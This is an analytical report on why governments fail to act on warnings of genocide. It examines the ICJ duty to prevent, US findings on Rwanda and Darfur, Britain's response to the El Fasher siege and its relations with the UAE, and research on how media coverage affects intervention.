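A state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will be committed, even if no court has issued a judgment and no foreign minister has made an announcement. From that moment, a state that has means likely to deter the suspected perpetrators must use them as far as circumstances permit.

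The court called this a duty of conduct. A state must use all means reasonably available to it, but it need not succeed. It cannot excuse itself by proving that its efforts would have failed. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the people who may commit the crime, which varies with distance and with political and other ties. A state may act only within international law, so the judgment does not authorise invasion.

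Under this test, Serbia had a heavy duty to act because it had close political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serb forces. The court found that Serbia had done nothing to prevent the massacre. However, the court did not award compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian action would have averted the killing.

The premise behind the Pentagon's warning was therefore wrong, because the duty to prevent genocide does not depend on whether a government uses the word. A warning can trigger the duty if it establishes a serious risk of genocide. A statistical estimate that a country has a few percent chance of a new mass killing would probably not do so. The warnings about El Fasher come much closer because they named the attackers and the ethnic groups they would kill. The court did not say what probability counts as "serious", and no court has ruled on the El Fasher warnings.

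The duty to prevent genocide is hard to enforce. A state breaches it only if genocide takes place, so nobody can win a case while there is still time to prevent the crime. ICJ judgments bind only the parties to a case, and the United States ratified the Convention on the condition that no state could bring a case against it there without its consent.

Sudan met a similar obstacle in 2025 when it sued the United Arab Emirates, accusing it of arming the RSF, which the Emirates deny. In May the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction because the Emirates had never accepted that part of the Convention. Under the 2007 ruling, the states with the closest ties to a perpetrator have the strongest duty to prevent genocide, and they also have the most reason to avoid the court's jurisdiction.

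### Findings on Darfur in 2004 and Sudan in 2025

In two later cases, an American administration used the word genocide while atrocities were still going on. In 2003, the Sudanese government and the allied Janjaweed militias began a campaign against non-Arab communities in Darfur. The following summer, investigators sent by the State Department interviewed 1,136 refugees in Chad.

Lorne Craner, who organised the Darfur investigation, remembered Secretary of State Colin Powell telling him, "There is not going to be another Rwanda." The remark comes from interviews by the journalist Rebecca Hamilton, quoted in the National Security Archive's *Characterization of Darfur violence as "genocide" had no "legal consequences" for U.S* (2011). Hamilton argues that a legal memo from June 2004 made it easier for Powell to use the word "genocide". The memo also suggested that a finding of genocide could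 spur other governments into stronger action.

On 9 September 2004, Powell told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that genocide had taken place in Darfur and might still be occurring, and that Sudan's government and the Janjaweed were responsible. He added that this finding required no new American action and that Washington was already doing what it could.

At the US administration's request, the Security Council set up an inquiry on 18 September 2004. In January 2005 the inquiry concluded that Sudan's government had not pursued a policy of genocide, though it found crimes that might be no less serious. The Council referred Darfur to the International Criminal Court that March, with the United States abstaining. A joint UN and African Union force took over peacekeeping there only at the end of 2007.

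The finding may have helped bring about the inquiry and, through it, the referral, but those steps concern punishment more than protection. The campaign had been under way for more than a year when Powell testified, so the finding could not have prevented its first and most destructive phase.

In Sudan's present war, the word genocide again came late. The RSF and allied militias killed thousands of Masalit people in and around El Geneina, in West Darfur, between April and November 2023. That December, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken found that both the army and the RSF had committed war crimes, and that the RSF had also committed crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing. On 7 January 2025, about eight months into the siege of El Fasher, he announced his finding that the RSF and its allies had committed genocide.

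On the same day, the US government imposed sanctions on the RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, and on seven RSF-linked companies in the United Arab Emirates. The Biden administration left office thirteen days later. Its successor froze most foreign aid within days, and hundreds of community kitchens in Sudan closed for lack of money. In September the new administration joined Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates in proposing a humanitarian truce, but El Fasher fell the following month. Sanctions and diplomacy are forms of action, but neither the finding nor anything that followed it produced a force to protect the city.

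### Cause or justification

These cases show that using the word genocide does not reliably lead to protection, but not whether avoiding the word, or talking of civil war, ever prevented protection. Such descriptions might lead officials to misjudge the violence and so fail to act. Officials might equally use them to justify a decision they have already made for other reasons.

US officials began to debate the word genocide only in the last week of April 1994, so their refusal to use it cannot have caused the decisions they made earlier that month. In a Pentagon memo on 11 April, five days after the plane crash, the answer to whether the government was willing to get involved was "not inside Rwanda…until peace is restored", according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Twilight Between Knowing and Not Knowing*. On 15 April the State Department instructed its diplomats in New York to oppose keeping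 the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda.

In those first days, officials feared another Somalia, where a UN mission had drawn American troops into deadly fighting the year before. The National Security Archive's *1994 Rwanda Pullout Driven by Clinton White House, U.N. Equivocation* (2015) concludes from emails and handwritten notes that political restrictions on peacekeeping were central to American thinking. Bushnell told American RadioWorks that she was still angry and horrified at the non-intervention policy she had worked under.

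Comparing private papers with public statements is a second way to test whether a description misled officials or was only used for presentation. If it misled them, it should appear in both. Intelligence analysts were using the word "genocide" in April and the department's lawyers accepted it in May, while spokesmen kept avoiding it, so the avoidance looks like a matter of presentation. Talk of a ceasefire, however, also runs through the private papers. It appears in Steinberg's email, the cable on Bushnell's conversation with Bagosora and the memo of 11 April in which the Pentagon predicted hundreds of thousands of deaths unless both sides returned to the peace process. At least some officials seem to have believed that ending the war was the way to end the massacres.

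In Bosnia, both policy and description changed while the history stayed the same. In May 1993, as the administration backed away from air strikes, Christopher told Congress that there were atrocities on all sides. Yet a secretary of state had already accepted that there was genocidal intent behind the ethnic cleansing, according to Taft and colleagues' memo, which attaches two 1993 papers on Bosnia. NATO began sustained bombing of Bosnian Serb forces in August 1995, and a peace agreement followed within three months. The same hatreds existed in 1995, so they had evidently not ruled out intervention in 1993, whatever ministers said about them.

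The words may still have done harm. Officials avoided "genocide" for weeks because, as Kreczko wrote in an email, they expected it to create political pressure. An early public finding, while governments were still deciding whether to keep peacekeepers in Rwanda, might have made withdrawal harder to defend. The later findings are a poor test of this, because officials tend to use the word once it has few consequences for them. Christopher and Powell both used it after their lawyers had told them that it carried no legal obligation.

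France is the obvious comparison. Its foreign minister, Alain Juppé, called the killings genocide in mid-May 1994, and French troops entered Rwanda on 22 June. But France had armed and supported the government whose forces were doing the killing, and concern for its image may explain both the word and the intervention. Better evidence that descriptions affect decisions would come from governments with similar interests that received the same warning but described the violence differently before they had decided what to do. Minutes showing that a minister changed position after hearing a different description would be better still. The available American papers record no such change. According to Power's article in The Atlantic Monthly, Clinton never assembled his senior advisers to discuss the killings during the genocide.

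## Competing diplomatic priorities: Darfur in 2003–2004 and El Fasher in 2023–2025

A government can believe a warning and describe the violence accurately, yet still hold back because acting would damage something it values more, such as a peace agreement, a military base or a trading relationship. Such a government may care about the people at risk, but more evidence of the danger will not change its decision because it already believes the danger is real.

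Critics can easily allege that a government held back to protect another diplomatic aim, but officials seldom put that motive in writing. The most useful evidence is an official's statement of what the government feared would happen if it acted, or a change in policy once the other aim is safe. Darfur provides two cases about twenty years apart, and some of the same communities were in danger both times.

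### Darfur and the southern peace talks

When rebels in Darfur took up arms in February 2003, Sudan's government was already negotiating an end to its war with the Sudan People's Liberation Movement in the south. That war had begun in 1983 and killed about two million people, mostly through hunger and disease. The United States, Britain and Norway backed the talks, which took place in Kenya and did not include Darfur's rebels.

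| Date | Darfur | Talks on the south | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | | Both sides agree that the south may vote on independence | |
| July 2003 | Amnesty International warns of a looming crisis | | |
| September 2003 | | Agreement on the two armies | |
| December 2003 | Jan Egeland, the UN's humanitarian chief, calls the situation one of the worst in the world | The parties miss a year-end deadline | |
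| 19 March 2004 | Kapila speaks on BBC radio | | |
| 2 April 2004 | Egeland reports ethnic cleansing | | Members issue a press statement |
| May 2004 | | Agreement on the main remaining political questions | First formal statement on Darfur |
| 30 July 2004 | | | First resolution devoted to Darfur |
| 9 January 2005 | | Final peace agreement | |

Mukesh Kapila had run the UN's humanitarian work in Sudan for about a year when he gave the BBC interview. He compared Darfur to Rwanda and said the main difference was the number of victims. By his own account, he had spent months raising Darfur privately with UN headquarters and Western governments, and had met diplomats who wanted to finish the southern agreement first.

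Diplomats had serious reasons to put the southern peace talks ahead of Darfur. The southern war had killed far more people than the fighting in Darfur, and an end to it was in sight. Ali Osman Taha, the vice-president who was negotiating with the southern leader John Garang, belonged to the same government that was attacking Darfur. Condemning that government might have strengthened colleagues of his who opposed any deal. A settlement would also bring Garang into national office, and its terms for sharing power and oil money might later serve as a model for Darfur.

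But this approach gave Khartoum a reason to stall. If outsiders would keep quiet about Darfur until the talks ended, prolonging the talks gave the government more time there. Colin Powell went to Kenya in October 2003 and obtained a promise of agreement by the end of the year, but the parties took more than a year longer. A deal that divided power and oil between two armed parties also gave people in excluded regions a reason to take up arms.

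The Security Council's July 2004 resolution gave Khartoum thirty days to disarm the Janjaweed militias and banned arms supplies to non-government forces in Darfur. By then the campaign had driven more than a million people from their homes. Stronger measures, sanctions on individuals and a referral to the International Criminal Court, came only in March 2005, less than three months after the final north–south peace agreement.

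That timing fits the explanation, but the Council's inquiry had reported in January 2005, which gave members a separate reason to act. The southern talks also do not explain why China, a large investor in Sudanese oil, abstained on the July resolution. Concern for the talks best explains the restraint of Washington, London and Oslo until the spring of 2004, when the militias were doing much of their worst damage.

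The settlement ended the southern war, and South Sudan became independent in 2011. The diplomats had delayed speaking out to secure this outcome, but nobody can show that speaking out earlier would have prevented it.

### El Fasher from the first warning to the massacre

The RSF grew out of the Janjaweed, and many of the people it threatened in 2023 had survived the earlier campaign. They lived in El Fasher or in large camps around it, which UN and African Union peacekeepers had protected until the end of 2020. Raymond warned in July 2023 that these crowded camps could become "kill boxes". His lab estimated that up to 1.5 million people were in danger.

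By November 2023 the RSF held four of Darfur's five state capitals, and the lab concluded that an assault on El Fasher was imminent. The siege did not begin until the following spring, so a sceptical official could have counted the warning as a false alarm. Raymond told British MPs on the International Development Committee on 23 June 2026 that Foreign Office officials had asked the lab in 2024 to say only once, when it was sure, that the city was falling (*UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention*, 2026).

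Kate Ferguson, co-director of the British charity Protection Approaches, also recalled being told not to "cry wolf". Officials can ask for a minister's attention only so often, so they have a reason to want certainty first. But people were already dying during the siege, and by the time anyone could be sure that the city was falling, few people could still leave.

The UN fact-finding mission describes how the RSF stopped food trucks, shelled markets and attacked community kitchens. Residents ate livestock feed and, when that ran out, animal skins soaked in water. Only one hospital was still working when the city fell.

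The Security Council's main response was resolution 2736, adopted on 13 June 2024, which demanded that the RSF halt the siege. Britain led the drafting as the Council's penholder on Sudan, the member that by custom leads work on texts about the country. Raymond told the committee that a confidential source then reported that the Emirates had ordered the RSF's leaders to stop the assault. At the same time, his team saw in satellite images that vehicles had stopped. Tens of thousands of people, perhaps more than 100,000, fled during the pause.

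Raymond thinks the attack resumed once the RSF and the Emirates saw that nobody would enforce the resolution. If he is right, this is the best available evidence that pressure on the Emirates could save lives. The images support the claim that the attack paused, but the explanation for the pause comes from one unnamed source. The RSF might also have stopped because it feared sanctions on its own leaders, or for military reasons.

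In early 2025 the danger moved to Zamzam, the largest of the camps. Raymond says he warned senior staff of the foreign secretary, David Lammy, of an urgent threat to the camp while they were travelling with Lammy in Chad. The RSF raided Zamzam in February and captured it between 11 and 14 April, killing more than 1,000 people, according to the UN mission. Lammy hosted an international conference on Sudan in London on 15 April. Raymond complains that Lammy had reporters with him in Chad and could have warned publicly of the attack.

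From May the RSF built more than 31 km of earth walls around El Fasher, which trapped those still inside. On 26 September 2025 Raymond's team told Britain's mission to the UN that the city was about to fall. The team also drafted a cable for an official at the mission to send to London, asking for contingency plans in case of genocidal killing. Raymond believes the official sent it but is not certain. The RSF took the city a month after the warning.

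Estimates of the death toll differ about tenfold. The UN human rights office's figure of more than 6,000 covers only the first days of the massacre. A UN News report on allAfrica, *'El Obeid Must Not Become the Next Crime Scene' Warn UN Investigators* (2026), gives that period as three days instead of six. Raymond bases his figure of 60,000 on reports from people on the ground, UN figures, Sudanese journalism and satellite images showing more than 150 piles that look like clusters of bodies.

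An image cannot show how many bodies are in a pile, and the RSF burned and buried corpses for months, so an exact count may never be possible. Monica Harding, an MP on the committee, heard in the Chadian border town of Adré that 90,000 refugees had been expected after El Fasher fell, but 45,000 came. That shortfall is alarming but does not establish a death toll, since some of the missing may have been detained or fled elsewhere.

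### The four British options

In 2024 British officials drew up four options for protecting civilians in Sudan and chose the least ambitious. The Independent Commission for Aid Impact, which scrutinises British aid spending, revealed this in a 2025 review. Officials reportedly decided to give extra money to the Red Cross and other aid organisations instead of starting a new protection programme. Arab News' *UK rejected plans to help stop atrocities in Sudan, says report* (2025), which summarises a Guardian article, attributes the choice to budget constraints. It adds that the government had been warned that El Fasher might fall and that ethnic cleansing and possibly genocide could follow.

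Ferguson, who dates the options paper to September 2024, disputes that money was the reason. She blames the department's lack of a strategy for atrocity prevention and an "ideological reticence" towards it among some officials working on Sudan. In her experience, officials facing a crisis asked for more evidence and faced no consequences for hesitating. The government had reportedly not updated its formal conflict assessment for Sudan since 2019, four years before the war began, which fits her account.

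Ferguson also described an interruption caused by a British general election. In May 2024 Andrew Mitchell, then a Foreign Office minister, asked her and a colleague for a list of people he should call about El Fasher and what he might say to them. The election was announced just as they sent it. British ministers are restricted in what they can do during a campaign, and Ferguson thought the incoming government was not well prepared to take over.

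Baroness Chapman, the minister for Africa, told the same hearing that she did not think ministers had ever rejected the most ambitious option on Sudan, and asked whether the four options had been put to them at all. She took on the Africa post only in September 2025, so her own experience cannot settle the question. Ferguson did not know who had made the decision either, but both accounts could be right if officials made it themselves.

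The choice is weak evidence that Britain put the Emirates first. A programme to protect civilians inside Sudan would have needed staff and money, but would not have required Britain to accuse anyone of arming the RSF. A shortage of resources and Ferguson's account of the department explain this decision at least as well. They do less to explain why ministers avoided naming the Emirates in public, since doing so would have taken almost no staff or money.

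### Whether relations with the Emirates came first

The charge depends first on whether the United Arab Emirates (UAE) armed the RSF, which UAE leaders deny. When Sudan accused the UAE at the Security Council in June 2024, the UAE's ambassador told the Sudanese government to stop "grandstanding" and end the war it had started, according to Middle East Eye. The UN fact-finding mission reports that the RSF appears to have received outside military support in breach of the arms embargo. The mission was still questioning several states about their involvement and did not name them.

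Raymond's evidence includes commercial data that his lab used to trace mobile phones from RSF headquarters in Darfur to companies in Abu Dhabi that he says the RSF's operations chief controlled. One phone travelled from Addis Ababa to Abu Dhabi in four hours. His team could find no commercial flight or aircraft signal to account for the trip, so he inferred that a military aircraft had carried the phone. The data are more direct evidence of contact between RSF personnel and the Emirates than of a supply of weapons.

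Raymond says he gave this information to Foreign Office officials in London on 15 May 2024, and they asked whether he would publish it. As he understood the request, the Emirates had threatened Britain with consequences if it confronted them, and the officials wanted an outside source to make the case. He declined because publication would have deprived his lab of a means of predicting attacks. His team instead published evidence of weapons linked to the Emirates. He also says officials spoke of "significant private pressure", a phrase quoted in Note's *UK prioritised ties with UAE over averting mass atrocities in Sudan*.

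Raymond told the committee he was certain the government had put the relationship first, but that officials never told him what the pressure was. Diplomats from other countries guessed that it was economic. Raymond saw no difference in the response after Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, which is equally consistent with a lasting interest in the Emirates and with the departmental culture Ferguson described.

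Some support for his account dates from well before his testimony. In June 2024 Yonah Diamond, a human rights lawyer, said people he met in Addis Ababa had told him Britain was discouraging other states from criticising the Emirates. AOL's *UK ‘tried to suppress criticism’ of alleged UAE role* quotes him but not the people he met. Middle East Eye, citing The Times, reported that the Emirates had cancelled four meetings with British ministers that April because they were angry that Britain had not defended them at the Security Council. Britain's deputy prime minister later made a secret trip to repair relations.

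The cancelled meetings make it plausible that Britain was under pressure, though they also show that it had not given the Emirates everything they wanted. Britain also continued to trade with the Emirates. According to Prospect's *The UK must do more to stop the violence in Sudan*, in September 2024 Britain licensed unlimited exports of one category of military equipment to the Emirates. Three months earlier, the Security Council had seen evidence that equipment in the same category was in Sudan.

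Chapman had not yet read Raymond's written evidence when MPs put the charge to her, but she rejected it, saying that she would be surprised "if it were as simple as that". She counted about a dozen countries involved in the war, several of which supplied drones to the RSF. She argued that a country willing to do that could easily cut its ties with Britain, and Britain would then lose any chance of bringing the parties together. She doubted that naming the Emirates would have helped El Fasher.

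Chapman's defence resembles the case for putting the southern talks first in 2004. She denies that Britain was protecting trade but accepts that it keeps quiet in public to protect a relationship it thinks it needs to end the war. Both arguments share a weakness, because private influence is only worth protecting if it changes something, and that becomes harder to show the longer the war lasts. If Raymond's source was correct, the June 2024 pause suggests that the Emirates could restrain the RSF and did so after a public resolution.

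Another explanation for inaction is Russia's veto, in November 2024, of a resolution on protecting civilians that Britain had helped to draft. After that veto, Britain could not have sent peacekeepers under a UN mandate. But it did not need the Security Council's permission to warn publicly that genocidal killing was imminent. Raymond puts such a warning first among the steps Britain should have taken, and thinks it would have helped even without mentioning the Emirates.

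The American case is similar but less well documented. The State Department reportedly had its own internal warning about El Fasher. In 2024 Washington named the Emirates a "major defence partner", a status it had previously given only to India. Gavin argues that no government able to penalise the Emirates is willing to do so, because each fears losing investment or military bases. This is her reading of their interests, and she cites no official who gave that reason.

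Concern for the Emirates probably limited what British ministers said in public, but the evidence does not show that it decided every British choice on El Fasher or that naming the Emirates would have stopped the massacre. The advice ministers received in 2024 and 2025, with their written replies, would show which consequences they weighed. Raymond asked for a parliamentary inquiry with access to those papers.

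### El Obeid in 2026

The RSF's next large target was El Obeid, which the army still held. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said on 3 July 2026 that the city had lived under "siege-like conditions" for 18 months. In three weeks of June, the UN verified 15 drone strikes in and around the city that killed at least 45 civilians. Strikes on power stations had cut the water supply and hampered hospitals. Raymond told MPs that only one road led in and out, so an attack during the rainy season, when cholera spreads, could drive everyone towards the same exit.

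Governments responded more quickly than they had over El Fasher. In *Foreign Secretary's statement on the UN Fact Finding Mission Report*, Cooper announced in February that Britain had sanctioned four senior RSF commanders and joined the United States and France in proposing them for UN sanctions. Will Hines, the Foreign Office's humanitarian director, told MPs in June that officials had turned warnings from Sudan into specific instructions for British embassies. He called this a new way of working and said it included contacts with Egypt and the Emirates.

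At the UN Human Rights Council's urgent debate on El Obeid, Britain warned that up to half a million civilians were at risk. Carroll (2026), in *UK Fails to Sanction UAE Despite Fears of Imminent Mass Slaughter*, points out that the foreign secretary demanded that the RSF stop attacking but did not call on the Emirates to stop arming it. Raymond had recommended naming the RSF's suppliers and announcing consequences for them. Chapman said that at the UN the week before, Britain had set out consequences for the RSF and the army.

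In September a bishop in the House of Lords asked what the government had said to the Emirates about a Human Rights Watch report alleging that fighters who committed atrocities in Sudan had passed through Emirati military bases. In its reply, published by UK Parliament, the government mentioned "regular conversations" with the Emirates but did not answer the question about the bases. It also listed sanctions on people suspected of supplying mercenaries and weapons or of financing the war through gold. Britain was supporting American efforts to renew the UN arms embargo on Darfur and, where possible, to extend its scope.

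The UK Parliament answer of 17 November mentions the siege of El Obeid but not a capture of the city. Diplomacy may have helped delay an assault, but so may the army's defence or the RSF's own plans. El Fasher also held out for about eighteen months before it fell.

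## Media coverage and pressure to intervene

A government that keeps quiet about atrocities to protect another interest might change course if its voters saw the victims on television every night. The claim that news coverage of suffering pushes governments to intervene is called the "CNN effect", after the American channel that pioneered round-the-clock news. Brookings' *The CNN Effect* (2002) gives the usual example, in which footage of starving children in Somalia pressured American officials into sending troops. Conversely, some people argue that the United States stayed out of Rwanda because news crews were elsewhere and the public did not know what was happening.

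If the claim is right, people who warn of atrocities should spend less time briefing officials and more time with journalists.

### Three effects under one name

Livingston (1997), in *Clarifying the CNN Effect*, complained that writers used "CNN effect" for three different things. One is agenda-setting, in which coverage moves a problem that mid-level officials would have handled routinely to the top of the government. James Baker, secretary of state under George H. W. Bush, thought television had done this for the war in Yugoslavia but not for Rwanda, where the excesses were "every bit as bad".

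Coverage can also speed up decisions. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had six days to weigh his options before the public knew of the threat. By the 1990s, reporters were asking the State Department's spokesman for a reaction before the embassy's full report had arrived. Faster decisions could narrow the warning-response gap where delay is the problem, but a government under pressure to decide quickly may also decide to stay out.

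Finally, coverage can impede a policy, either by revealing military plans or by turning the public against an operation. In October 1993, television showed a crowd dragging a dead American soldier through Mogadishu, and President Clinton decided to withdraw from Somalia. Officials still feared a repeat when the killing began in Rwanda six months later, so those pictures may have contributed to inaction there. Colin Powell, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought such footage would instead make Americans "madder" if they believed in the cause.

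Of the three versions, agenda-setting is the one that could turn an ignored warning into action. Livingston thought it was the most important if true, but also that it had the most problems.

### Which came first in Somalia

Heavy media coverage and intervention often occur together, but that does not show that coverage causes intervention. Journalists may follow the troops, or a severe crisis may attract both. Dates help to distinguish these explanations, because coverage that begins after a decision to intervene cannot have caused it.

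Livingston and Todd Eachus plotted news stories on Somalia against eleven official steps between July and December 1992. Coverage on the broadcast networks rose fivefold almost overnight after the White House announced a relief airlift on 14 August. It surged again after Bush approved the deployment of 28,000 troops in late November. The government's aid agency had already shipped about 12,000 tons of food to Somalia in 1991, long before the networks gave the country much coverage.

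Robinson (2000), in *The News Media and Intervention*, looked more closely at Bush's decision of 25 November to send troops. In the period before the decision, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* together averaged 0.8 articles a day on Somalia, and CBS's evening news gave the country three and a half minutes in three weeks. Between the decision and the landing on 9 December, the newspapers averaged nine articles a day and CBS broadcast more than 131 minutes. Most of that coverage supported the operation.

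This is strong evidence against the popular story, but Livingston goes too far in treating it as logically conclusive. The August surge came three months before the decision on troops, and Bush may have remembered the pictures. Politicians can also act because they expect bad coverage.

Some officials wanted the coverage. According to Livingston, staff at the disaster relief office and their allies in Congress used journalists to get the White House's attention. CNAS's *Working Case Study* (2020) credits a few members of Congress with drawing in the press and the president's staff. British officials may also have wanted publicity in 2024 when they asked Raymond whether he would publish his phone data linking the RSF to Abu Dhabi.

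### When coverage moves a government

In Robinson's "policy-media interaction model", media coverage can influence a government only if that government is uncertain, either because it has no policy or because its members disagree. The coverage must also be prominent for several days, sympathetic to the victims and critical of the government for not helping them. An uncertain government has no settled position to answer its critics with, whereas one that has made up its mind will defend its policy and wait for the story to pass.

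Bosnia in July 1995 met both conditions. After Srebrenica fell on 11 July, the two newspapers averaged eight articles a day for a week, and CBS led with the story for four days. Reporters sympathised with the refugees and criticised Western policy. American officials were divided over whether to use force if the Bosnian Serbs attacked Gorazde, another UN safe area. On 23 July, the United States threatened air strikes to protect Gorazde.

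Coverage of Kosovo in 1999 was at least as heavy. The same newspapers ran more than 1,000 articles between 1 April and 26 May, while NATO was bombing Serbia, whose forces were driving ethnic Albanians out of the province. Many of the articles criticised the decision not to send ground troops. The Clinton administration had ruled out an invasion and did not change its position. It did not even authorise the attack helicopters that NATO's commander had requested to protect refugees.

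Robinson concludes that certainty matters more than coverage, and that coverage can trigger air strikes but not the deployment of ground troops. E-International Relations' *Media as a Driving Force in International Politics* summarises later research in similar terms. The difference between air strikes and ground troops matters because protecting civilians often requires troops, such as the brigade Raymond proposed for El Fasher.

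This conclusion rests on only three cases, and only one of them involves a threat of air strikes. The usual explanation for the American threat over Gorazde is that Washington wanted to prevent the collapse of the UN mission, although Robinson also cites accounts that mention the media. The reasoning may also be circular, because a government that gave way tends to look uncertain in retrospect. A convincing test would measure uncertainty from documents written before the decision.

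The Kurdish crisis of 1991 supports Robinson's point about settled policy. When Saddam Hussein's forces crushed a rebellion in northern Iraq that March, the United States stayed out despite gruesome pictures. It intervened only after Kurdish refugees massed on the border with Turkey, a NATO ally that did not want them to stay. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later said that Turkey's anxiety was "fundamentally what motivated us". Former officials have a reason to deny that television drove their decisions, but the order of events supports Scowcroft's account.

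### Coverage before the violence

All these cases concern crises that were already under way. Jakobsen (2000), in *Focus on the CNN Effect Misses the Point*, argues that the media largely ignore conflicts before and after the violent phase. If so, conflicts get little coverage while violence can still be prevented, so coverage can hardly prompt governments to prevent it.

American television hardly covered Rwanda before April 1994, although the country's civil war had begun in 1990. In *Guerrillas in the mist*, Silverstein complained that the American media rarely noticed Africa except during brutal wars, natural disasters or famines, and that even then reports often ignored the human side. Livingston reports that American broadcast networks also ignored the killing of about 50,000 people in neighboring Burundi in 1993.

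Jakobsen also thinks that coverage makes prevention harder, because it leads governments to spend more on emergency relief and less on slower work to prevent wars or rebuild after them. On this view, a warner who gets a famine onto the evening news may divert funds from a country where the killing has not started.

His argument applies less well to atrocities that unfold over months. The siege of El Fasher lasted long enough that reports of its early stages could have helped prevent the final massacre.

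### The Olympics as a natural experiment

Counting news stories before and after a decision does not fully separate the effect of coverage from the severity of the crisis. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, found a way to separate the two for natural disasters. They examined whether each of 5,212 disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002 received help from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, and found that about 19% did.

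Evening news programmes have a fixed length, so a big story leaves less time for others. The Olympic Games take up airtime but do not affect how many people a foreign flood kills. If disasters during the Games receive less relief than equally severe disasters at other times, the most likely reason is that fewer of them made the news.

Two storms in India illustrate how competing news can affect disaster relief. The first killed 250 people at a quiet time for news. The networks covered it, and the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid. About a year later, in May 1999, another storm killed 278 people on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks did not cover the storm, and its victims received no US government relief.

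Eisensee and Strömberg also measured "news pressure", the number of minutes that the networks gave to the day's top three items, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. Each extra minute reduced the probability of coverage by 1.63 percentage points and the probability of relief by 1.19 points. If news pressure affects relief only by displacing coverage, dividing one number by the other gives the effect of coverage itself:

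effect of coverage on relief = 1.19 / 1.63 ≈ 0.73

Coverage raises the chance of relief by about 73 percentage points for disasters that make the news only when little else is happening. With more controls, the estimate is 68 points and has a standard error of 25, so the true effect could plausibly be as small as 20. Across all disasters, the average effect is probably no more than 16 points, because the worst ones receive help anyway and many small ones never do. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

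Rival news might also distract officials directly, which would exaggerate the estimated effect of coverage. To check this, Eisensee and Strömberg left out the third of observations with the highest news pressure in each year. The estimate hardly changed, though it became less precise.

This study is the best evidence that coverage can change what a government does, but its finding does not transfer easily to atrocities. It excludes wars and other man-made crises. An ambassador could start the relief process by declaring a disaster, which at the time released up to $25,000. Sending troops costs far more, puts soldiers at risk and usually requires a decision by the head of government. The finding is more relevant to inexpensive measures such as emergency aid or a public warning.

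The study also found that a food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 times as many people as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of coverage, and that disasters in Africa needed about 45 times as many deaths as those in Europe. Fetzer and Garg (2025) find that cross-border reporting still favours earthquakes over droughts and rises strongly with the number of dead. If wars follow the same pattern, an African city starving slowly under siege is likely to get little coverage until many people have died, both because it is in Africa and because its people are dying of hunger.

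### Rwanda

Journalists covered the Rwandan genocide once it began. Hirji found in *Between Victims and Perpetrators* that *The New York Times* covered Rwanda almost every day during the roughly 100 days of killing, often with several articles a day.

Much of the early reporting was misleading, however. In a thesis on the three main American broadcast networks, Harvey concludes that they often presented the genocide as African "tribal warfare". Roger Winter, director of the US Committee for Refugees, had just returned from Rwanda and wrote an article explaining that a political clique was behind the killing. IFEX reports that most American papers he approached, including *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, rejected it. A Toronto paper published it on 14 April.

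Competing news also helped limit coverage of the Rwandan genocide. Many correspondents who might have gone to Rwanda were covering South Africa's election, according to USAGM's *VOA Marks 20 Years Since Rwandan Genocide with Panel Event*. A panellist told VOA that *The Wall Street Journal* had no staff in Africa outside South Africa.

When American officials decided in mid-April to oppose keeping UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, they faced little of the coverage that Robinson's model requires for the media to influence policy. More coverage might not have changed their decision, because they had ruled out involvement within days of the first killings, and by Robinson's account even critical reporting has little effect on a settled policy.

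On 25 April, *The New York Times* described what appeared to be a methodical killing of Tutsi across the countryside. The same day, Steinberg complained in an email that press stories made Washington look idle. Officials evidently cared about the coverage. They responded to it with lists of diplomatic efforts, and they avoided the word "genocide" partly to limit pressure to intervene.

The large American relief operation came in July, when refugees in Zaire were dying of disease and dehydration. Livingston points out that delivering food and water to people in camps was far less risky than fighting the militias would have been. Coverage may have helped bring about the relief, but the lower risk explains it equally well.

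### Sudan

Sudan received little coverage even before the current war. Livingston counted mentions of thirteen humanitarian emergencies in American news from January 1995 to mid-May 1996. The last column below shows his count of newspaper mentions divided by the number of people at risk.

| Country | People at risk (millions) | Mentions in *The New York Times* | Mentions on ABC News | *Times* mentions per 100,000 at risk |
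|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bosnia | 3.7 | 2,633 | 833 | 71 |
| Rwanda | 2.5 | 401 | 49 | 16 |
| Somalia | 4.0 | 312 | 69 | 8 |
| Sudan | 4.0 | 190 | 8 | 5 |

Bosnia had a NATO operation with American troops for part of this period, which again suggests that coverage follows official action. *Media and Conflict* (Hawkins, 2000) describes how such saturation coverage takes attention away from every other crisis.

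In 2004, Darfur competed with Iraq for news coverage. *Another Africa Calamity*, a *Los Angeles Times* opinion piece, complained that the Iraq war was using up foreign news budgets and that the *Chicago Tribune* had sent its Cairo bureau chief back to Baghdad. Yet publicity may have had some effect. Two weeks after Kapila's BBC interview, Security Council members issued a press statement on Darfur. Egeland also reported ethnic cleansing that day, so the statement cannot be attributed to the interview alone.

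The available comparison of media coverage for Sudan's war since 2023 is indirect. Vision of Humanity's *Unequal Attention* (2025) compares the number of news articles with the number of civilian deaths in conflict. The median was 1,663 articles per death in high-income countries and 17.4 in low-income ones. Wars between states received about 870 articles per death, compared with about 18 for civil wars with foreign involvement. Sudan is a low-income country whose civil war has foreign backers, so its coverage per death is probably near the low end of both comparisons, but Vision of Humanity gives no figure for Sudan.

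Raymond's team had briefed British officials repeatedly, so a lack of press coverage cannot explain why they were unprepared for El Fasher. More coverage could only have increased the political pressure to act. Robinson's reasoning implies that it would have had little effect, because the government had a settled policy of not criticising the Emirates. Eisensee and Strömberg's reasoning suggests that it might have had some effect, since a public warning would have required little of the government. The evidence from Sudan does not show which is right.

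### Satellite images and social media

Satellites and phones have made it easier to cover places that reporters cannot reach. Raymond's lab published satellite images of El Fasher throughout a siege that few foreign journalists could witness. But images of burned roofs and earth walls lack the human faces that make television compelling.

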